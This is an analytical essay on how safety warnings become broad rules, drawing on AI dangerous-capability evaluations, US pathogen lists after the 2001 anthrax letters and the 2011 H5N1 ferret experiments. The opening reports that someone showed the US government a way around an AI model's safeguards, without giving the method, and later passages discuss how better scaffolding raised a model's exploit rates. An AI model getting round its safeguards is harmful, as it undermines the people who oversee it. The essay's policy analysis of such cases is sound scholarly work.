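# How Safety Warnings Become Broad Bans and Restrictions

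## From a test result to a rule: the steps and the terms

A capability warning is a report by people who tested or studied a system, method or organism that it can cause a specific harm. Governments and companies often respond with a rule. Since the 1990s, many of these rules in biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI have restricted far more than what the researchers found to be dangerous, or have restricted something else.

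Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side of a recent example. By its account, someone had shown the US government a way around the safeguards of its AI model Fable 5, and the demonstration revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to ensure it complied. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the directive the most significant US step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

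### Terms

In AI, many capability warnings come from a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can help with, or carry out, a seriously harmful task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a success proves the model has the ability and so sets a lower bound on what it can do, but a failure proves little because a better way of using the model may succeed. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

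Uplift is how much more a person can do with a tool than with what was already available, which is called the baseline. If novices complete 30% of a task with a chatbot and 25% with a search engine, the uplift is five percentage points. If a report gives only the 30% figure, readers can't calculate the uplift. Many of the abilities tested are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both protective and harmful purposes. For example, engineers who repair software flaws and thieves who exploit them both need to know how to find them.

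A proxy is something easy to measure, such as a list of species or an amount of computing power, that a rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to control. Evaluations use proxies too. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers assume their test tasks resemble real attacks, so a rule based on an evaluation can rely on two proxies, one in the rule and one in the test. A blunt instrument is a rule that defines its scope by a broad category, such as a topic, a nationality or an amount of computing power, rather than by the danger itself.

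### How a finding changes on the way

A warning typically passes through six forms: the technical result, the authors' summary, a press release or executive summary, an official's understanding, a legal category, and the behaviour of the people who must comply. Along the way it tends to lose the test conditions, the comparison with a baseline, the uncertainty and the limits of scope. Researchers have measured several of these steps, mostly in health science and psychology, so their findings are probably a better guide to which way warnings change in AI and biosecurity than to how much they change.

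Suppose a model with a purpose-built debugging tool and ten attempts per program exploited seven of ten flaws that testers had planted in small programs, while a free scanner found six of the ten. The paper's summary might read "the model exploited 70% of flaws". This leaves out the tool, the ten attempts, the fact that the flaws were planted, and the scanner's result, which was the baseline.

This kind of widening can start in a paper's abstract. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, coded 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and found that 54% contained a generalised conclusion. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity, used the present tense where the past tense would have limited the claim to the sample, or recommended action. They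 did not judge whether the evidence supported these conclusions, so the 54% is not an error rate.

Press releases can also drop a study's uncertainty. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers behind them. A third of the releases on correlational studies made a stronger causal claim than the paper did, and 40% of those containing advice made it more direct than the paper did. When a release overstated causation, 81% of the news stories did as well, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases misled the journalists. Exaggerated releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage, and releases with caveats did no worse, which weakens the usual excuse for overstatement. Bratton, Adams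 and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, later reported a decline in causal overstatement in press releases.

Chatbots now write some of these summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the originals. For medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking the models for accuracy made overgeneralisation slightly more likely. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while three others overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The kinds of change matter more here than the rates, especially the shift from describing a result to recommending an action.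 In the invented example, that shift would turn "the model exploited 70% of flaws" into "access to such models should be restricted".

What reaches an official has often passed through several people. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, gave the first person in each of 15 chains some media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent, and had each participant tell the next about it, up to ten in a row. In one typical chain the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that speakers had added on the way. Negative statements died out more slowly than positive ones. The listener's sense of danger moved roughly as

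new view = old view + 0.45 × (message − old view),

where both views run from 0 to 1 and "message" is the share of negative statements among those that took a side. A listener who starts at 0.5 and hears a message that is 90% negative moves to 0.68, and then passes on a version slanted to match. In the team's simulations, a neutral message sent through a worried group ended up repeating the group's own worry. Officials have documents and expert staff, which these volunteers did not, so the experiment probably overstates how much they lose. But an agency that already fears a technology resembles the worried group.

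Next, a lawyer has to turn the official's concern into words that an inspector can apply. "Models above a certain size" is easier to check from outside than "models that exploit planted flaws when given a debugging tool," but a rule based on size can lose all connection to the danger. Some widening is still defensible. Barnett and Thiergart argue that because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, safeguards have to go beyond what the model has demonstrated, and nobody can be certain how far.

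Those who must comply with a rule add their own safety margin. A laboratory that cannot tell whether a rule covers an experiment may drop the experiment, and a company that cannot easily separate the customers a rule covers from the rest may cut off all of them.

### Instruments, from narrow to broad

Officials who take a warning seriously can choose among instruments of very different reach.

1. Fixing the flaw. The developer repairs the software or closes the gap in the safeguards, and nobody else has to change anything.
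2. Disclosure duties. Developers or laboratories must report tests, incidents or plans, and may carry on working.
3. Case-by-case review. A committee or agency looks at each worrying project and decides on its facts.
4. Tiered rules. The law sorts activities by risk and adds obligations at each level.
5. Licences. Nobody may carry on the activity without permission, and the applicant has to make the case for it.
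6. Funding pauses. The government stops paying for a line of work for a time, though private money may continue.
7. Bans.

The order is approximate, since a ban on one procedure affects fewer people than a licence for a whole industry. The amount officials need to know falls more reliably down the list. Someone has to understand exactly what a flaw is to fix it, but officials can ban a category just by naming it. If a warning reaches officials without its conditions and baseline, the instruments at the top of the list therefore become hard to use, while those at the bottom stay as easy to use as before.

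### A hypothetical example

Suppose a field has 1,000 projects, 10 of them hazardous. Officials cannot tell which, so they restrict a category of 100 projects that includes 9 of the 10 hazardous ones.

| | Restricted | Unrestricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 91 | 899 | 990 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule stops 90% of the hazards, but 91 of the 100 projects it restricts are harmless, so defenders and critics can both cite a true figure of about 90%. The rule is over-inclusive because it restricts harmless activity, and under-inclusive because it misses a hazard.

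Let C be the value lost when a harmless project stops, and H the harm a hazardous project would do. If restriction prevents that harm completely, the rule is better than no rule when 9H is greater than 91C, that is, when H is more than about ten times C.

Suppose reviewers instead examine each of the 100 projects, at a cost of 0.1C per project. They clear 80 of the harmless projects and one of the hazardous ones. Compared with the blanket rule, review saves 80C, costs 10C and adds one H. Review is therefore better if H is below 70C, and the blanket rule is better if H is above 70C.

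People who disagree about a blunt rule may therefore agree on how many harmless projects it stops and differ only about H. If the feared harm is a pandemic, H could exceed any plausible multiple of C. A large H also makes the one hazard outside the category, which the restriction doesn't cover, more important.

### The case for bright-line rules

Legal scholars have long debated when a crude line is better than a careful judgement. "No work with the organisms on this list" is a rule, and "take reasonable care with dangerous organisms" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to follow and enforce, because each person has to work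 out what "reasonable" requires and an adjudicator has to work it out again later. A rule is therefore worth the extra effort when it governs many decisions. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is, which is the case for predictability.

Bright lines also leave less to argue about. A laboratory knows far more than a regulator about its own costs and precautions, and under a standard it can use that advantage to argue that it acted reasonably. It is harder to dispute whether an organism is on a list. The protection is partial, since a developer who knows the size threshold can stop just short of it.

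Speed is harder to reconcile with Kaplow's analysis, because a good rule takes study before anyone can write it. Officials in a hurry skip the study by borrowing a category that the law already contains, such as nationality. The resulting rule is quick to make and easy to apply, but it also covers the 91 harmless projects. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, a distinction that is easy to miss in arguments over broad rules. A rule can fix its content in advance and still be specific and narrow, for instance by naming three organisms and two procedures.

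### Two accounts of why warnings lose their detail

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, someone voices a perception of danger, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it more believable. The cascade continues because people who know little take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, which is rational for each of them, and because people who have doubts keep them private to avoid losing approval. Some activists, companies and officials, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, try to start cascades that suit their aims, selfish or not.

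Both motives lead people to drop caveats. People who adopt a belief from others take the conclusion without the test conditions, and an official who asks about the baseline can look careless about safety. Kuran and Sunstein say cascades often do good by forcing neglected problems into the open. Their remedies, including peer review and better insulation of civil servants from mass pressure, are meant to separate serious risks from minor ones. This is difficult with a new capability because calling an alarm excessive requires an independent estimate of the risk, and there may be none in the first weeks after a warning.

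The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, policy ideas developed inside and outside government, and politics. Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a policy window, which is often brief. Attention tends to move faster than anyone can design a solution, so the proposals that succeed are usually ones that somebody had already prepared. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, distinguishes "problem brokers", who press for recognition of a problem without proposing a solution, from policy entrepreneurs, who supply one. Researchers who publish a capability warning and stop there are acting as problem brokers, and the rule that follows may be one that somebody else drafted for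 another purpose.

Kingdon's theory better explains rules that miss the finding altogether, and Kuran and Sunstein's better explains rules that exaggerate it. Neither is easy to test. DeLeo and colleagues concede that scholars have applied Kingdon's terms loosely and defined them in different ways. Crises also do not open windows automatically. In work by Birkland that Signé cites, the effect of a crisis depended on whether organised groups were ready to use it. On AI, Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when people discussed the economics of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. This is some evidence against the simple view that public alarm drives the rules. If Kingdon is right, a carefully worded summary will not be enough to produce a narrow rule, because somebody must also have drafted that rule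 before the window opens.

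## US pathogen lists before and after the 2001 anthrax letters

The US government already had a list of dangerous organisms when letters containing anthrax spores reached newsrooms and Senate offices in autumn 2001. Officials had drawn up the list in the 1990s to control shipments between laboratories. After the letters, Congress based much stricter laws on it, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Those laws still govern who may hold these pathogens.

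### What specialists warned of

The events that alarmed specialists in the 1990s involved specific people and weapons. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over Kameido, a district of Tokyo. The attack caused no known infections, because the cult had grown a vaccine strain. Two years later the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. *Pathogen Security* lists both attacks and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing among the events behind the later US rules. Also in 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

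Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that the main task of specialists in biological weapons was to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood was difficult or impossible to assess, and that they developed scenario exercises to do this. The best known is Dark Winter, which four organisations ran on 22 and 23 June 2001. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) report in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that twelve current and former senior officials played members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, as described in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, smallpox appeared in Oklahoma City and spread to 25 states and 15 other countries in thirteen days of game time. Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, told a House hearing a month later that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

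The Dark Winter exercise began with a smallpox attack already under way, so it could not show how likely such an attack was or where the attackers would get the virus. Its lessons were about vaccine stocks, hospitals and coordination between federal and state governments. Tighter control of US laboratories would have done little to prevent the simulated attack, since only two laboratories in the world officially hold smallpox virus, and one of them is in Russia.

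The anthrax letters came less than four months later. The National Academies count 22 cases, five of them fatal, and report that the FBI spent 600,000 investigator hours on the inquiry. In October 2001 the microbiologist Paul Keim identified the anthrax as the Ames strain, which he found chilling because of its connection to US government laboratories (Moughty, 2011, *Paul Keim*). Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, eventually became the government's top suspect but died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the danger had come from someone with authorised access to the strain in a secure building, but Congress didn't know that when it wrote the new laws.

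### From shipments to possession

The first law, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, responded to the kind of purchase Harris had made. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress was worried about how easily people could obtain disease-causing agents. It told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the dangerous ones, which became known as select agents, and to set procedures for transferring them. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* notes that the Act referred to regulating possession as well as transfer. But in practice only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register, so a laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without reporting it.

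Congress closed that gap in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from handling select agents and made it a crime to possess any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required every holder of a listed agent to register and everyone with access to pass an FBI check. Anyone who knowingly held a listed agent without registering could go to prison for up to five years. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, applicants for the check complete a form and two fingerprint cards, which the laboratory's responsible official sends to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group.

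The 2002 Act also set criteria for HHS to use in choosing which agents to list. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) gives them: the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else the HHS Secretary considers appropriate. Apart from the last, these criteria all concern the organism. The danger in the 1990s cases had also depended on who wanted the organism, which strain they had and whether they could spread it. An inspector can check which species someone holds but not what they intend to do with it, so the species was used as a proxy for the danger.

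The law also used proxies for the owner's intentions. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) lists grounds for refusing access that include a felony conviction, illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and citizenship of a country that the government considers a sponsor of terrorism. An employee with a clean record, such as Ivins, would have passed these checks.

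Because the lists named species, they also covered organisms that anyone could dig up. Valley fever, a lung disease caused by a soil fungus, affects 50,000 people a year and is common in southern Arizona. According to Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*, the rules forced John Galgiani, who directed a research centre on the disease in Tucson, to halt work on why it was spreading there. HHS took the fungus off the list in 2012.

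### The Iowa State collection

Two common claims about the destruction of Iowa State University's anthrax collection are weak. Critics often cite it as a harm caused by the new rules, and doc.surf's *2001 anthrax attacks*, an online encyclopedia entry, repeats the claim that it hampered the FBI's investigation.

Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection on 11 October 2001, two weeks before the PATRIOT Act became law. Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state* (2002) explains that news reports had linked the attacks to an "Ames strain" from the university's home town, and that government offices were going to require a round-the-clock guard, at $30,000 a month. The university asked the FBI, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) about destroying the cultures, and all three agreed. Staff then steamed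 more than 100 tubes overnight and burned them. CNN (2001) reported the loss of a "single sample" alongside the FBI's struggle to solve the case.

None of the tubes was labeled "Ames strain", although some labels were incomplete or cryptic. The strain came from Texas, but an Army laboratory misnamed it because the sample arrived in a container bearing the Ames address of a USDA laboratory. Old isolates might still have helped scientists build a family tree of anthrax strains, but the university said that a national repository already had the genetic material. This account comes largely from the people who chose to destroy the tubes, so it isn't neutral, but nothing in it suggests that the FBI lost important evidence. The FBI made a more serious mistake when it destroyed a sample that Ivins had supplied in February 2002, according to The New York Sun's *FBI Destroyed Unique Anthrax Strain*.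 It did so because he had not prepared the sample as a court order required. Keim's laboratory had kept a duplicate, which investigators tested years later.

The episode shows how a laboratory behaves when keeping an organism suddenly becomes more burdensome. Laboratories faced the same choice again in 2012, when the CDC listed the SARS virus. The Scientist's *Cranking Up Biosecurity* reported that laboratories without the required protections would have to upgrade or get rid of their stocks.

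### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents went there to investigate. Butler signed a statement that he had destroyed the vials by accident, then withdrew it and said that investigators had pressured him. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges against him.

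A jury convicted him on 47 of the charges in December 2003. Of these, 44 concerned money, mainly clinical-trial payments that the university said it should have received. The other three concerned a package of plague samples he sent to Tanzania without the right licence and labelling. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

The scientist was convicted of fraud and of breaking older shipping and export rules, although people often say he was jailed under the new pathogen laws. The case may still have frightened other researchers, because it began when a scientist reported a problem. In 2003, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the attorney general that it could discourage people from doing pathogen research. If the prosecution also discouraged researchers from reporting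 missing samples, it made the rules harder to enforce.

### What the rules cost research

Laboratories expected the rules to be expensive. In December 2002, Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that they would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year, for a total of at least $35 million. Researchers also faced delays. Wilkie reports in *Today's World* that Nancy Connell, who had $3 million from the Department of Defense to study how people respond to anthrax infection, waited nearly three years for the strain she needed.

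Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the overall effect in a 2010 study in the journal *PNAS*. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control. One measure was the number of papers published per million dollars of US research funding. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) gives the averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

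| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The team concluded that select-agent research had become perhaps two to five times as expensive. But papers on the control organism also became more expensive, which the select-agent laws cannot explain. Dividing out the control's increase leaves a fall in papers per dollar by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

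Even these adjusted figures may overstate the effect of the laws. The team could not match grants to the papers they paid for, and much of the new biodefence money went on secure buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers. A sudden increase in funding can also lower the number of papers per million dollars, even when a field publishes more. A field that goes from 17 papers on $1 million to 30 papers on $10 million drops from 17 papers per million dollars to 3. The study shows that anthrax papers became much more expensive, but not how much of the increase came from the rules.

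Other results in the study contradict the simplest version of the critics' case. After 2002, the number of papers rose, as did the number of researchers and the rate at which new ones joined. Research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But turnover increased among select-agent researchers and not among those studying the control organism, so the field may have lost experienced people even as it grew.

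### What the lists achieved

The strongest argument for the lists is that before 2002 the government didn't know who held dangerous pathogens. When reporters asked Iowa State in October 2001 whether it had anthrax, staff had to search a building with more than 1,000 rooms and about a dozen microbiology laboratories to find out. Registration gives investigators tracing a stolen strain a list of holders to start from. After the 2002 Act, police also no longer needed a fraud charge to deal with someone like Harris.

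The programme still finds listed agents in unregistered facilities. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) cites a CDC notice that reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Some of the agents belonged to researchers who had left, and others had obsolete names.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and USDA run together, reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases in 2024 among its 230 registered organisations. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the agent was recovered in the ninth. None of the releases made anyone ill. The programme refused access to 18 people, while 8,902 held active security assessments. These figures are reassuring, but they can't show that the rules prevented an attack. Attacks were also very rare before 2002, and Wells and colleagues point out that the government has no mechanism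 for testing whether the rules reduce the risk.

Even without such a test, the scale of possible harm can justify burdensome restrictions on smallpox, but hardly on a soil fungus. This is the main reason to treat listed organisms differently from one another.

### Tiers, and the list in 2025 and 2026

The list grew from 46 agents and toxins in 1996 to 79 in 2008, according to Wells and colleagues. In 2010 President Obama issued Executive Order 13546, in which he directed HHS and USDA to shorten the list and identify the agents that posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. The departments judged each agent on 20 criteria, including how easy it was to acquire, produce and spread. They cut the list to 66 and placed 13 agents in a new highest-risk category, Tier 1.

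Laboratories with Tier 1 agents need at least three security barriers. They also need a police or security response within 15 minutes, or barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until help arrives. Staff undergo continuing assessments of their suitability, report worrying changes in themselves and their colleagues, and attend yearly briefings on insider threats. These duties fit the FBI's account of the anthrax letters far better than the 2002 rules did, but were introduced about ten years later. After tiering, laboratories with other agents largely kept their existing duties, which ended only when an agent was removed from the list.

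Agents are slow to come off the list. Wells and colleagues found no published criteria for removing an agent from the list or from Tier 1, and they describe a loop in which the rules discourage research that might show an agent had become less dangerous. In 2020 the CDC asked for comments on the list, and 325 of the 335 responses supported removing at least one of three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch. According to the Federal Register, HHS agreed to the removal because the disease has low mortality, rarely spreads between people and can be treated effectively. The removal took effect in January 2025. The three species had been among the agents that laboratories were most commonly registered to hold.

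USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) must now directly consider whether listing an agent would harm research on a disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. Congress added this test in 2018, according to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024). The criteria that Congress set for HHS do not include this test. APHIS also removed African horse sickness virus, which is deadly to horses, because it spreads only through insects and so would make a poor weapon. This reasoning is closer to the original worry about terrorism than a judgement based on deadliness alone.

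The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) records five removals in all. It also shows that Nipah virus moved up to Tier 1 and that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin stayed there, although HHS had proposed moving them out of Tier 1. In March 2025 the list had 63 entries, 15 of them in Tier 1. In September 2026 the CDC proposed a new form for reporting unregistered agents, with comments open until 9 November.

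The list also misses shorter dangerous sequences because it covers only whole genomes, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. A list of names is also a poor guide to what a laboratory may do to an organism it has permission to hold. That question became central when researchers altered bird flu viruses in 2011.

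## The bird flu experiments of 2011 and the funding pause of 2014

In 2011 two research groups produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. At the time, H5N1 was known to have infected about 600 people and had killed nearly 60% of them. It rarely passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread among mammals.

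Experiments like these are called gain-of-function research. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) defines the term as any modification of a biological agent that gives it new or enhanced activity, which covers a great deal of ordinary biology. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, points out that the public dispute has been about a much smaller set of experiments, those that make H5N1 spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. The use of one name for both this small set and the whole field has confused the argument over rules ever since.

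### What the public heard and what the papers reported

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, long before anyone outside a small circle could read the paper. On 29 February 2012, he described the same virus in very different terms at a meeting in Washington. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reported the change for the journal *Science*, and *Science versus Spin* (Sandman, 2012), a chronology by a risk-communication consultant, traced it statement by statement.

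| | Accounts from September 2011 to January 2012 | Fouchier in February 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between ferrets | As efficient as seasonal flu | Less efficient than seasonal flu |
| Ferrets infected through the air | Died; ABC News reported that all 40 did | None died or became severely ill |
| Danger to people | "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" | Few would become severely ill, because earlier flu infections would protect them |

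In the experiments Fouchier described in Washington, the virus spread to three of four ferrets in neighbouring cages, and in a second round to two of two. The ferrets that died had received very high doses directly into their lungs. The published paper, *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets* (Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues, 2012), agrees with this later account. It reports that no ferret died after catching the virus through the air, and that an existing antiviral drug worked against it.

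Kawaoka's virus combined a surface protein from H5N1 with the remaining genes of the 2009 pandemic flu. *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (2012) reported that infected ferrets lost weight and had lung damage, but none died. The group said it did not know whether the same changes would let a wholly avian H5N1 virus spread. Kawaoka had already written in January 2012 that the virus did not kill ferrets, but most press coverage was about Fouchier's virus.

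Fouchier blamed the press for the early accounts and said that both the Malta talk and the original manuscript had described the ferrets as sick, not dead. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no recording of the talk and the original manuscript never became public. But the evidence against his explanation is fairly strong. A *New Scientist* reporter who covered the talk wrote that the airborne virus killed ferrets, and Sandman found no sign that Fouchier or anyone at Erasmus asked for a correction. Michael Imperiale, who had read the manuscript as a government adviser, told *Science* that it had led readers to believe airborne infection was lethal. Erasmus also posted a question-and-answer page that began with the claim that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought". Nobody had tested the virus in humans, but the claim stayed on the page until about the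 time the paper came out.

In the health studies described earlier, the exaggeration often came from press releases. Here much of it seems to have come from the senior scientist, who at first had reason to stress the work's importance and later had reason to reassure people. The error had reached the scientific literature by February 2012, when *A Plea for Caution*, an article on the risks of laboratory-bred flu, described Fouchier's virus as highly efficient at killing the ferrets it infected.

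### The advisory board's two decisions

In October 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of scientists and security experts, to review both manuscripts. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. NIH announced this on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The recommendation was not binding. Michael Osterholm, a board member, later said that the board had deliberated for hundreds of hours and voted unanimously.

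This was an unusually narrow response to a capability warning. It applied only to parts of two manuscripts and left everyone free to go on working. It depended on a way to get the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, was surprised to learn afterwards that no such system existed, according to CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012). The government promised to build one, but the board was still calling for it the following March.

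On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day moratorium on research with such viruses. In mid-February the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu researchers in Geneva. Most of them thought that withholding details made neither scientific nor practical sense, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a public information campaign. They also extended the moratorium, which lasted until January 2013. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had paid for the experiments, attended and said that most participants had arrived believing that all the ferrets infected through the air had died. After the meeting, NIH asked the board to look at revised versions of the manuscripts.

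The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012, talked to both groups and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

The twelve in the majority thought that Fouchier's mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly harmful and able to spread through the air, and that the paper therefore gave little immediate help to an attacker. The six in the minority thought that the virus did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the natural strain it came from. The ferret results gave each side some support, because airborne infection had been mild while high doses in the lungs had been fatal.

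They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority believed that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in animals and choose strains for vaccines. It also worried that countries where H5N1 was common would stop cooperating if the United States withheld useful information. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently, so searching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. It added that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

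The board's mistaken belief that the virus killed ferrets through the air only partly explains why it first voted for secrecy and later changed its mind. Seven board members told *Science* after Fouchier's Washington talk that the clarifications did not, at first sight, change their views. One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, said the problem was a new ability to spread among mammals, whatever the virus did to these particular ferrets. Yet the majority in March relied heavily on the view that the virus was not both lethal and airborne. A clearer first manuscript might not have prevented the December request, but it would have let the board debate the right question from the start.

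*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Some of the board's critics had no stake in flu research. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, David Fidler, who taught international law at Indiana University, said that the United States had paid for the research and then wanted to censor it. The board itself drew a similar lesson, that officials should look for these problems early in a project and not when a manuscript is ready to print. Because no guidance existed for gain-of-function experiments that give animal viruses new hosts or new ways of spreading, the board also asked the government to provide it.

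### An export licence for a manuscript

Some Dutch officials wanted to stop publication altogether, but no law allowed it. The government instead turned to export controls, which the European Union uses to keep weapons technology from spreading. It decided that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export and required a licence. Van der Bruggen says that officials saw export controls as the only instrument available, which makes this a clear case of a government using a category already in the law.

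The category fit a scientific paper poorly. EU rules exempt fundamental research from the controls but not applied research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption. But as van der Bruggen observed in Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Fouchier had also described the work as a route to vaccines and to preventing bird flu, which sounds applied. Publishing the same article in a Dutch journal might not have needed a licence, even though anyone could then have read it online within minutes. It was also unclear how scientists should handle conference talks and e-mails, and Fouchier had already announced the main result in Malta without a licence.

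In mid-April 2012 Fouchier said he would submit the paper without an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012), a letter to the Dutch parliament, shows that the minister had taken the American board's favourable advice into account.

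Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. A district court in Haarlem sided with the government in September 2013, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar studies in the Netherlands would now need permits too. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. It held that Erasmus had nothing to sue over because it had received its licence, so the lower court should never have taken the case. The decision left open whether the research was fundamental or applied, and whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen thought that most researchers would keep applying for one, since the only way to find out whether they needed it was to risk prosecution or to sue before publishing.

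The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a small permanent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project, which would have suited the problem better. It reasoned that an experiment's danger depends on the circumstances as well as the organism, and that results can surprise researchers, as Fouchier's had. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying its existing offices had enough expertise.

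### The 2014 accidents and the pause

By then the argument had moved from terrorists to accidents. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mistakenly shipped live anthrax and, separately, a dangerous flu strain, and staff found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus. On 17 October the White House announced a pause in new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments while the government worked out a policy.

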